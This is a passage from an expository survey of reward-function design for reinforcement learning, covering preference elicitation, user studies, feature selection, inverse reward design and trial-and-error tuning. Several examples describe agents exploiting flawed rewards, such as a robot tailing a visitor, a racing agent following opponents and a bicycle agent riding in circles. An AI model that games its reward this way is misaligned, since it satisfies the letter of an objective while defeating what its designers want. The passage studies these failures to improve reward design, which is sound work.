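At 10 seconds per answer, 200 questions would take 33 minutes, while typing in all 900 rewards at the same speed would take two and a half hours. In the smaller problem, which has 50 rewards, the method can ask more than 50 questions, but saying whether a reward is above 40 is easier than saying exactly what it is. Finding every reward precisely with yes-or-no questions would take much longer, because narrowing each range to less than 1% of its original width takes seven questions per reward, or 6,300 questions for 900 pairs.

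The answers in these experiments came from a program that had access to the true reward function and answered every question correctly and consistently. People may give different answers on different days, and the method described here treats each answer as final. Suppose the true cost of a bump is 150, but the owner mistakenly says that it is more than 250. The method then treats the long corridor as certainly best and stops with a calculated regret of zero, while the robot loses 0.75 minutes on every trip.

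Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over a long series of questions. If a person answers each question wrongly with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake is only 13%. Many of these mistakes would probably be minor, because people are most likely to go wrong when $b$ is close to the true reward, and then the new bound is only slightly off. But the proof that the resulting policy is optimal holds only if every answer was right.

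### The time the computer needs

The program has to recalculate the minimax regret after every answer while the user waits. This problem is NP-hard, and Regan and Boutilier's original exact method became slow as problems grew. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) sped this up by ignoring policies that can't be optimal for any reward function within the bounds. To find the largest loss, the program only has to compare its policy with the remaining ones, called nondominated policies, because they include the best policy for every possible reward function.

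On random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took about a tenth of the time that the earlier method needed. But the program has to find the nondominated policies first, and there can be a great many. In tests with 64 states, their number depended heavily on how many separate numbers made up the reward function:

| Numbers in the reward function | Nondominated policies, on average | Average time to find them |
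|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When Regan and Boutilier increased it from 4 to 64 and kept the size of the reward function fixed, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3 to 11. A large building with a simple reward function may therefore be easier to handle than a small one where every state-action pair has its own reward.

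The program can do most of this work before it asks the first question, and it doesn't need to find every nondominated policy. With 256 states and six reward numbers, it found the first 500 policies in under two hours. Using only those, it calculated the minimax regret to within about 2% in less than 0.4 seconds on average. That is fast enough to question a user interactively, but six reward numbers are very few compared with the 5.2 million entries mentioned at the start.

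*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) includes a more realistic test, using a model of a system that helps people with dementia complete everyday tasks such as washing their hands. At each step, the system can wait, give a prompt or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to work but are also more intrusive. The reward function adds up terms for finishing the task, making progress, delay and prompting. A caregiver has to supply the values of these terms. The model has 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown reward numbers.

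For this test, Regan and Boutilier kept the list of policies short enough for each regret calculation to take no more than a second. They assumed the caregiver would take ten seconds to answer each question, and during that time the program removed policies that earlier answers had ruled out and added new ones. After about 12 questions, its upper bound on regret had fallen to 20% of the starting level, and after about 60 it had found the optimal policy. A version that never updated its list needed almost 35 questions to reach 20% and then levelled off at about 18%.

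Assuming each answer takes ten seconds, 60 questions take ten minutes and 12 take two. But the caregiver's answers were also simulated, and nobody measured how long a real caregiver would need. Someone might easily spend more than ten seconds deciding how much delay would justify a more intrusive prompt for their own father.

In a companion paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier developed ways to choose questions when the reward is a sum of separate terms, as it is here. One answer can then apply to many state-action pairs. For example, if the caregiver says how bad a strong prompt is, that answer applies at every step of the task.

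### Asking for comparisons instead of numbers

In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) assume that the user can rank the rewards from worst to best. Instead of asking for numerical rewards, they ask the user to compare collections of rewards, and only when necessary.

The method modifies value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value by finding the best available action. The rewards have no numbers yet, so the program can't calculate an ordinary value. Instead, for each action, it lists how many rewards of each kind the agent can expect, with later ones discounted. A robot might get the worst of three kinds of reward for a bump, the middle one for an ordinary step and the best for a delivery.

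Sometimes the order is enough to compare two lists. For example, one ordinary step and one delivery are better than two ordinary steps, whatever the numbers are. But the order doesn't determine whether one bump and one delivery are better than two ordinary steps. In such cases, the program first checks whether the user's earlier answers determine which list is better and, if they don't, asks the user. Each answer rules out some possible reward functions, so later comparisons need fewer questions. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

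That limit doesn't guarantee a small number in practice. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, found that the original method needed 189 questions on average for the two-server problem and 170 for the dementia problem. They made three changes:

- **Waiting.** The program lists all the actions before it asks anything. If a third action is clearly better than two others, the user never has to compare those two.
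- **Choosing informative questions.** The program prefers questions that should rule out many possible reward functions or settle other comparisons, whichever way the user answers.
- **Tolerating small errors early on.** In the first rounds, the program discards an action that is almost certainly worse, without checking. It reduces this tolerance towards zero as it continues, so that early mistakes don't affect the final result.

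Each change reduced the average number of questions further:

| Version of the method | Two servers | Dementia assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| With waiting | 109 | 115 |
| With waiting and informative questions | 87 | 78 |
| With all three changes | 66 | 71 |

The 71 comparisons for the dementia problem are close to the 60 bound queries that Regan and Boutilier needed, but the two programs start with different information. Regan and Boutilier's is given the form of the reward, a sum of terms with 12 unknown numbers. Weng and Zanuttini's is given the order of all the rewards, and its comparison counts don't include the work of ordering them. Sorting even ten rewards from scratch by comparing pairs can take 22 comparisons, although a user may be able to see the order at once if the rewards are simple.

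Gilbert and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to compare options than to assign numbers, and that bound queries can be hard to answer. This is plausible when the question involves one bump and one delivery. But the lists contain expected, discounted amounts, so a user might have to compare 0.3 bumps and 4.1 deliveries with 0.1 bumps and 3.6 deliveries, along with several other rewards. That isn't obviously easier than saying whether a bump is worse than 250 minutes of delay. We can't tell from the experiments which is easier, because here too the answers were simulated.

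### How long people take

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) timed 15 people, recruited online, on three small tasks. Ten of the participants had never taken a course in AI. In one task, a robot moved a suitcase. In another, it stacked blocks, and in the third, a self-driving car picked up a passenger and had to keep its battery charged.

For each task, the participants watched a video of the behaviour they were supposed to produce. They then described it in two ways, in random order. To write a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at its destination". To write a reward function, they filled in a table of facts and actions, where the number in each cell was the reward for taking that action while that fact was true.

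| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 82.0 | 148.5 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 20 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Correct descriptions | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |

The paper doesn't give a unit for the times, but they must be in seconds, because in minutes the six descriptions would have taken each participant more than eleven hours. Writing a reward function therefore took about two and a half minutes, 81% longer than writing a goal. With six or seven facts and four or five actions, each table had roughly 24 to 35 cells, so participants spent about four to six seconds per cell, including cells they left at zero. The assumption of 10 seconds per entry is at least the right order of magnitude for a simple task.

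The mental demand scores come from one item of a standard workload questionnaire. Participants also reported more effort, frustration and time pressure when they wrote rewards. Most (87%) found goals easier to write. They also seem to have rated their own performance higher with goals, although they got far fewer goals right than rewards.

Most mistakes in the goals came from including facts that were true only in the middle of the video. A participant might select "the robot is holding the suitcase" because the robot picks it up, although it has put it down by the end. The goal then requires the robot to hold the suitcase and to have delivered it at the same time, which is impossible. In a reward function, a positive number for holding the suitcase can be harmless or even help describe the behaviour, as long as delivering it still gives the highest total.

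The standard of correctness was also looser for reward functions than for goals. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, but a reward function counted as correct even if the behaviour in the video was only one of several optimal ones. By the paper's formal definition, even a table of all zeros would be correct, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Four of the 21 correct reward functions left more than one behaviour optimal. Without them, the share of correct reward functions would have been 38%, still about twice the share of correct goals.

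In a follow-up with five new participants, Rani and colleagues added animations to the videos to show when a fact stopped being true. Participants got 11 of 15 goals (73%) and 10 of 15 reward functions (67%) correct. The large gap in the original study therefore seems to have come mostly from the videos, though five people are too few to be sure. Clearer videos didn't make reward functions quicker to write. Participants took 167 seconds on average to write one, compared with 93 for a goal.

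A third group, of 15 people, worked only on the suitcase task and scored each fact instead of each combination of fact and action. Two thirds of the goals and two thirds of the reward functions were correct. The reward functions took 120 seconds and the goals took 84 seconds. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions helped people write rewards in the main study. The figures don't really support this, because a larger share of reward functions was correct without actions than with them, and this group did only one of the three tasks.

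People seem to be better at reading simple reward functions than at writing them. Another 15 participants saw a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, with no significant difference in time taken or mental demand. This was probably an easier test than the one Muslimani and colleagues gave their practitioners, who did worse when they had to compare two reward functions by the numbers alone.

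The tasks also left out much of what makes reward functions difficult to write. The outcome of every action was certain, the participants could see all the relevant facts, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. The participants also knew exactly what behaviour they wanted because they had just watched a video of it, but someone designing an insulin-dosing system has no such video to work from.

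Applied projects rarely seem to publish how many hours their experts spend on a reward function. Booth and colleagues limited their experts to an hour, so their study doesn't show how long the experts would have needed to get the numbers right.

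## Which features should the reward be written in?

In the dementia problem, Regan and Boutilier's program had to find only 12 numbers for 3,012 state-action pairs, because the reward was a sum of a few terms. Designers who write rewards by hand save work in the same way. They choose some measurable quantities, the reward features, and multiply each by a weight:

$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \phi_i(s,a)$$

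Here $\phi_i(s,a)$ is the amount of feature $i$ that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The owner's earlier answers about the delivery robot supply four weights, which are enough to score any trip:

| Feature | Weight | Amount on one trip | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes elapsed | −1 | 7 | −7 |
| Bumps | −200 | 0 | 0 |
| People squeezed against the wall | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
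| Percentage points of battery charge | −0.2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | −9.2 |

These four numbers replace the 5,242,880 entries of the full table, since the program can calculate any entry when needed. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) use the same form in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from people's comparisons. They assume the designer has already chosen the features, so only the weights remain to be found.

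The drawback is that two trips with the same feature totals get the same score, whatever the weights are. This happens because there are few features. A weighted sum could express any Markov reward if every state-action pair had its own feature, but the designer would again have millions of numbers to set. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the choice of features limits the reward however flexibly a program combines them. Even a large neural network gives the same reward to two situations if all its inputs are the same in both.

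### A rug that isn't on the list

Suppose the lobby has an antique rug that the robot shouldn't cross. Driving across it saves half a minute and a little battery charge, and nobody is in the way. With the four features in the table, crossing the rug scores higher than going round it for any sensible weights. Rewarding the robot for using more time or battery would send it round the rug, but would also make it waste time or battery everywhere else.

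The designer has to add a feature, such as metres driven on the rug, because asking the owner more questions about minutes and bumps doesn't help. If the rug is 4 metres wide and each metre carries the same penalty as a minute, crossing it adds a penalty equal to 4 minutes to save half a minute, so the robot goes round. But the designer may not think of the rug, especially if the test building doesn't have one.

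### One harm counted twice

Whenever the robot bumps into someone, it also makes an emergency stop. A designer who considers the two features separately might set a penalty of 200 minutes for a bump and another 200 for a stop, because a stop usually means the robot has hit someone. The total penalty for a bump is then 400 minutes. The corridor saves three minutes but carries a 1.5% risk of a bump, so the expected penalty for bumps rises from 3 minutes to 6. The robot therefore takes the longer route, although the owner considers the two routes equally good.

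Splitting the penalty of 200 between the two features corrects the total, and any split works as long as every emergency stop comes with a bump. The choice of split matters once the robot can stop in time. If the whole penalty is on emergency stops, a stop that prevents a bump is penalized as much as hitting someone, so the robot has no reason to brake.

### Units

The battery feature is measured in percentage points. If a software update changes the unit to a fraction of full charge, the same trip's battery use is recorded as 0.06 instead of 6. With the weight still at −0.2, the penalty falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.012, and the robot would use up half its battery to save seven seconds. The correct weight is now −20. If a designer makes the opposite mistake and uses −20 with percentage points, the penalty for that trip's battery use is 120 minutes, more than half the penalty for a bump.

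For the same reason, the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much the feature matters. The weight on bumps is 200 times the weight on minutes, but a robot that bumps into someone on one trip in a thousand loses, on average, 0.2 points per trip for bumps and 7 for time. Bobu and colleagues rescale their features so that the weights reflect relative importance. The weights then depend on the range used for the rescaling, as swing weights do.

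### Stand-ins that the agent can game

The earlier stand-in for bothering people, the number of times the robot comes within half a metre of someone, has a loophole. A robot that follows a visitor down the whole corridor, 30 centimetres behind, adds only one to the count, so it scores better than a robot that quickly passes two people and adds two. The count was a reasonable measure of bother for robots that weren't trained to reduce it.

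Shi and Knox recommend using several stand-ins, chosen so that the agent can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Here the designer could also penalize the number of seconds spent within half a metre of someone, so that following the visitor lowers the reward. But the features would then overlap, so the designer would have to set their weights together to avoid counting the same harm twice.

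Choosing a good stand-in is hard even in a simple example. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions in driving by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Both may be very low when a car brushes a cyclist at low speed, but they are high when a car brakes hard to avoid a child.

### Effects that aren't proportional

A weight on minutes penalizes every minute equally. Suppose a nurse collects parcels 6 minutes after ordering them and has no use for any that come later. The robot can deliver both parcels after 5 minutes, or one after 1 minute and the other after 9. In both plans the delivery times add up to 10 minutes and the score is −10, but in the second plan one parcel arrives too late to be used.

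The designer can keep the weighted sum and change the feature, for example by counting the parcels that arrive after six minutes. (The state must then include the time since each order.) Bobu and colleagues do something similar for a robot arm that shouldn't carry coffee over a laptop. Their feature is

$$\phi_{\text{laptop}} = \max(0.3 - d,\; 0)$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance to the laptop in metres. Moving from 10 to 20 centimetres away reduces the feature, but beyond 30 centimetres extra distance makes no difference.

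How much one feature matters can also depend on another. Driving fast is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous in a crowded one. A reward that adds separately weighted terms for speed and the number of people nearby penalizes extra speed equally in both. The product of speed and the number of people nearby works as a feature, but the designer has to know about the interaction to write it.

### When the agent can't observe a feature

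A designer can often measure things during training that the agent can't. Suppose a building has ten floors whose lobbies are identical except that only one has the rug. Ceiling cameras detect when the robot is on the rug, and the reward function subtracts 1 for each metre it travels there. The robot's laser scanner detects walls and people but not floor coverings, and none of its inputs identify the floor it is on.

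The robot now gets different rewards for the same observation and action. If it visits all floors equally often, the penalty for crossing a lobby averages 4/10 = 0.4 minutes, while crossing saves 0.5 minutes. The reward function is correct, but the robot can't tell from its observations which lobby has the rug, so it learns to cross them all.

The Markov assumption also fails for the robot. Given only the scanner reading, the chance of a penalty on the next metre is 10%. But if the robot has just received a penalty, it is on the rug and will probably receive another on the next metre. The past therefore helps predict the reward even when the present observation is known. The assumption would still hold if penalties occurred independently on each metre, because the hidden cause would then act only as noise.

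Giving the robot a floor sensor, or telling it the floor number, solves the problem. Letting it remember its last reward helps less. It could then turn back after one metre of rug, but only while it still receives rewards, which usually stop after training.

The agent also needs to observe some things that don't appear in the reward at all, because its value estimates need inputs that predict later rewards. If the lift is working, a delivery takes 4 minutes. If it is broken, the robot drives to the lift, turns back and takes the ramp, for a total of 14 minutes. The reward for the first minute is −1 either way. Suppose the lift works 80% of the time and the program that estimates values has no information about it. Its estimate for driving to the lift is

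$$0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times (-14) = -6$$

Without knowing whether the lift is working, the robot always tries it first, because going straight to the ramp takes 8 minutes. It wastes 6 minutes whenever the lift is broken. The agent therefore needs "lift working" as an input, even though the feature doesn't need a weight in the reward function.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers are likely to forget features, the agent could treat the reward function as evidence of what they want rather than a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. Rob then encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't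 penalise, and drives through it.

Alice's reward function says nothing reliable about lava because she wrote it for places without any. A reward that penalised lava heavily would have led to the same behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, and work backwards from the written weights $\tilde{w}$ to the intended weights $w$:

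$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ contains the agent's average feature totals in training when it follows the written reward. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is how likely the weights seemed beforehand. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so the formula favours weights for which the written reward was a particularly good choice.

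If the delivery robot trained in a building without rugs, its total for "metres on the rug" was zero whatever it did, so the rug term in $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is zero for every weight. The written reward therefore narrows down the weights for minutes and bumps but not for the rug.

The agent then plans cautiously by sampling weights that fit the evidence and choosing the path with the best worst-case reward. If the sampled weights for the rug are −5, 0 and +5 per metre, crossing 4 metres of it could be as bad as a 20-minute delay, so the robot spends half a minute going round.

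Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler tests, where the robot's features identified the terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally would drive into. It also did well in a test with two sensors whose readings matched during training but differed on lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The written reward didn't show which sensor to trust, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors registered as the target.

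In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers for each square whose typical values depended on the terrain. The simulated designer wanted +1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of these three. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava fitted the evidence as well as the written one did. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. There was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava square as the target, and the robot then planned as if the label were right.

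The method depends on the sensors registering that something is new. If nothing in the delivery robot's inputs distinguishes a rug from bare floor, it has no reason to be cautious on the rug. The prior also has to include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain represented by the red, green and blue values of its colour, where a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the agent can consider rewards outside the set the designer can write, so a designer could work with four simple features while the robot reasons about fifty.

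A cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A delivery robot might refuse to cross a newly painted floor. The calculation also requires solving many planning problems, which was manageable on small grids. The experiments used simulated designers, with randomly chosen rewards in the simpler tests. The model assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, but real designers make systematic errors, like the experts who scored each state by how good it looked.

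A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. The program then looks for one set of weights that fits all of these rewards. The designer no longer has to find a single reward that works everywhere, but a rug that appears in none of the environments remains a problem.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

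People watching a robot can often see that something is wrong before they can say which feature is missing. For example, an owner might push the robot off the rug. A program whose only features are minutes, bumps and battery charge will interpret the push in terms of those, and may infer that the owner likes long trips.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot should learn less from a correction it can't explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend this to whole demonstrations. For a correction, the program calculates a confidence score:

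$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*} \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, and $u^{*}$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and the constant $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. If someone wants a robot arm closer to the table and pushes it straight down, the two pushes are nearly equal and the confidence is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have brought the arm equally close to the table, so the confidence is low. This suggests that the person cares about something other than the distance to the table.

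In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and a program tried to explain their movements using a set of known features. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, which was a known feature, the program assigned high confidence to the right explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not a known feature, the program assigned low confidence to every explanation. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the program assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation, that people were avoiding the laptop. A known feature that is correlated with a missing one can therefore hide that a feature is missing.

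In another study, 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. Some corrections concerned the angle of the cup, which the robot had no feature for. On these tasks, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method that trusted every correction, and it did no worse when the robot had the feature it needed. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for doing the task the way they wanted. That makes sense, because the robot had only avoided learning the wrong thing and still had no feature for the cup's angle.

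The 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues adds a way to teach the missing feature. When confidence is low, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. The person doesn't have to supply any numbers. The program assumes that the feature decreases at every step, so a trace with 31 states, about the average length, provides

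$$\binom{31}{2} = 465$$

ordered pairs for training a neural network to calculate the feature. After that, the robot needs only a few corrections or demonstrations to find the weight.

An expert could teach simple features, such as the distance to the table, with four traces. In a simulated version of the task, 12 people with technical backgrounds gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the correct ones than random features were. When one feature was missing, adding a version taught by these novices led to more accurate rewards than using a neural network to learn everything from an expert's demonstrations. When the robot had to learn all of its features from novices, their features gave no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues suggest that teaching with a mouse in a simulator made the features noisier.

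The participants had also been told which features to teach, whereas the owner of a delivery robot would have to work out that the rug was the problem. Some features are also awkward to teach this way. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which is too abstract for people to know how to demonstrate, and constraints that switch on suddenly. The edge of a rug is a constraint of this kind, because being 1 centimetre off the rug is as good as being 3 metres off it.

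### Features that people forget to demonstrate

A feature on the list can still get the wrong weight if the person paid it too little attention while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features in the variation between demonstrations. Suppose an owner steers the delivery robot through the lobby ten times. It always stays about a metre from people, but its distance from a glass cabinet varies from 20 centimetres to 2 metres. The owner may not care about the cabinet, or may have been watching the people instead.

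Merker and colleagues first simulate how much each feature varies when a demonstrator cares about it and when they don't. If the real demonstrations look more like those of someone who doesn't care, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. For example, if the distance from the cabinet still varies in the new demonstrations, the owner probably doesn't care about it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests produced significantly more accurate rewards than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations.

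Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The program keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks pairs of paths that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the program asked few questions. In a study with people, telling them which features to focus on also helped.

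Learning from these explanations relies on the assumption that people ignore all other features when they choose. An owner asked to focus on the cabinet may still prefer the faster path, and the program would then treat a preference about time as one about the cabinet. Both methods also need a list of candidate features at the start, from either the designer or a language model, and the robot won't ask about the rug if it isn't on that list.

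### Choosing features before setting weights

Shi and Knox try to make the list more systematic. Their three-step method starts with a description of the task in ordinary language.

In the first step, the designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until reaching something that matters for its own sake. In driving, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. For the delivery robot, "stay off the rug" might lead to "don't damage the building", which is more useful because it also covers the glass cabinet and wet paint. The designer then finds measurable outcomes for each objective.

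In the second step, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and removes redundant ones. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The aim is to cover every outcome that matters at the lowest total cost of measurement. Here is a small example with invented costs:

| Outcome | Cost to measure | Direct causes |
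|---|---|---|
| Metres driven on the rug | 4 | None |
| Dirt on the wheels | 7 | None |
| Stains on the rug | 6 | Metres on the rug, dirt on the wheels |
| Wear on the rug | 9 | Metres on the rug |
| Cleaning bill | 12 | Stains on the rug |

Suppose the designer cares about wear and the cleaning bill. Measuring both directly costs 21. Measuring the two root causes, metres and wheel dirt, costs 11 and accounts for everything else. The cheapest choice, at 10, is to measure metres, which account for the wear, and stains, which account for the cleaning bill.

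For larger graphs, Shi and Knox treat the problem as flow through a network of pipes, where each outcome's capacity is its cost. The set with the lowest total cost is the tightest bottleneck between the root causes and the outcomes that matter, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

The designer has to know the causal links, though, and a cause missing from the graph makes the result wrong. If visitors' shoes also stain the rug, metres driven and wheel dirt don't fully explain the stains. Even with a complete graph, a weighted sum of the causes can't always replace the effect. If stains depend on metres multiplied by dirt, driving on the rug with clean wheels leaves none, but a reward with separate weights for metres and dirt still penalises it. The rule for covering outcomes doesn't account for such interactions between causes.

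Replacing an effect with its causes can also make the reward less adaptable. If the owner covers the rug with a plastic sheet, driving over it no longer harms it, but a reward based on metres driven on the rug still makes the robot go around it.

In the third step, the program finds the weights by asking for comparisons between two trips, each described by its feature totals. If the owner prefers trip A to trip B, the weights must satisfy

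$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) \ge 0$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the totals. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and the program chooses questions that cut through the middle of what is left. It makes the trips up, so they needn't be ones that the robot could actually take.

For $n$ features, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the size of the initial range and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. With five features, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 500 and $n \log_2 \kappa$ is about 45. With ten features it is about 100. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so the actual numbers could be several times larger or smaller. But any method needs more than a handful of questions, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note. Five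 weights have four independent ratios, and finding each to one part in a hundred takes at least $4 \log_2 100$, or about 27 answers.

Shi and Knox don't test their method with people or in simulation, so it is unknown whether the non-experts it is meant for could reliably draw the causal graph or answer questions about invented trips. Like Regan and Boutilier's method, theirs treats every answer as correct. Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so some remain whichever answer is given, and the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistaken answer.

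## How do engineers set and adjust rewards in practice?

Engineers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error, as Booth and colleagues found in their survey. Knox describes the process as a cycle:

1. The designer writes a first version of the reward function, often a weighted sum of a few terms.
2. The designer chooses a learning algorithm.
3. The agent trains until it has a policy.
4. The designer watches how the agent behaves, changes the terms or weights if something looks wrong, and goes back to step 3.

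In each round, designers tend to fix whatever fault they have just seen. Sony's designers rewarded their Gran Turismo agent for progress around the track and subtracted points for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. Mathewson recounts that the progress reward alone wasn't enough to make the agent try to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent, because following earned plenty of progress without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for passing, and the agent learned to overtake.

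A change can also introduce a new fault. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by a number for how well its heading matches the command, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite direction. A robot that faces the right way and drives forward at speed 1 earns 1 × 1 = 1, but so does one that faces the opposite way and reverses at speed 1, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. The robots trained faster with this version, but they learned to drive backward whenever the command pointed behind them. According to the tutorial, that may be acceptable. A designer who disagrees could count backward speed as zero, but would have to train the robots again and check for other changes in their behavior.

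### One reward in full

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka trained a simulated car to drive through a roundabout in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019). Knox and colleagues, who wrote to them for missing details, give the complete reward function. The program calculates it every tenth of a second and adds up the terms:

| Term | Reward | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
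| Speed $v$, in metres per second | $\min(v,\; 10 - v)$ | Standing still, and driving faster than 5 m/s |
| Steering angle $\theta$, in radians | $-0.5\,\theta^2$ | Sharp steering |
| Collision | −10 | Hitting something |
| More than 2 metres from the planned route | −1 | Leaving the lane |
| Each time step | −0.1 | Taking too long |

The weights are hard to compare until they are in a common unit. At any speed up to 5 m/s, the car earns 10 points per metre from the first term, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps. The penalty for a collision therefore cancels the reward from one metre of driving.

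A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. At 5 m/s it earns 9.8 points per metre after the time penalty. If the route is 125 metres long, as Knox and colleagues assume, a crash at the halfway point that also takes the car out of its lane costs

$$62.5 \times 9.8 + 10 + 1 = 623.5$$

One metre before the end, the same crash costs only 9.8 + 10 + 1 = 20.8. The reward therefore penalises a crash halfway through the roundabout about thirty times as heavily as one at the exit, although the damage is the same. Chen and colleagues told Knox's team that they had tuned the reward by trial and error, so they may have kept the 10 simply because the trained car drove well enough with it.

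### Why designers add hints

The steering term describes how to drive rather than what a good drive achieves. Designers add hints like this because an agent with a sparse reward may never succeed by chance. Suppose the delivery robot must pass ten junctions with three exits each, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ attempts. At one attempt per minute, it would take an average of 41 days to reach the desk for the first time.

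Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. As a result, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

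Riding in circles earned points under that reward for the same reason as the loop on Knox's grid. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, and it loses no points for moving away during the other half. At 1 point per metre, it can collect about 60 points per lap for as long as it stays upright.

### Hints that cancel out

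Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over a whole trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted hints add up to

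$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \ldots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these two cancel. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and every later state except the last, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

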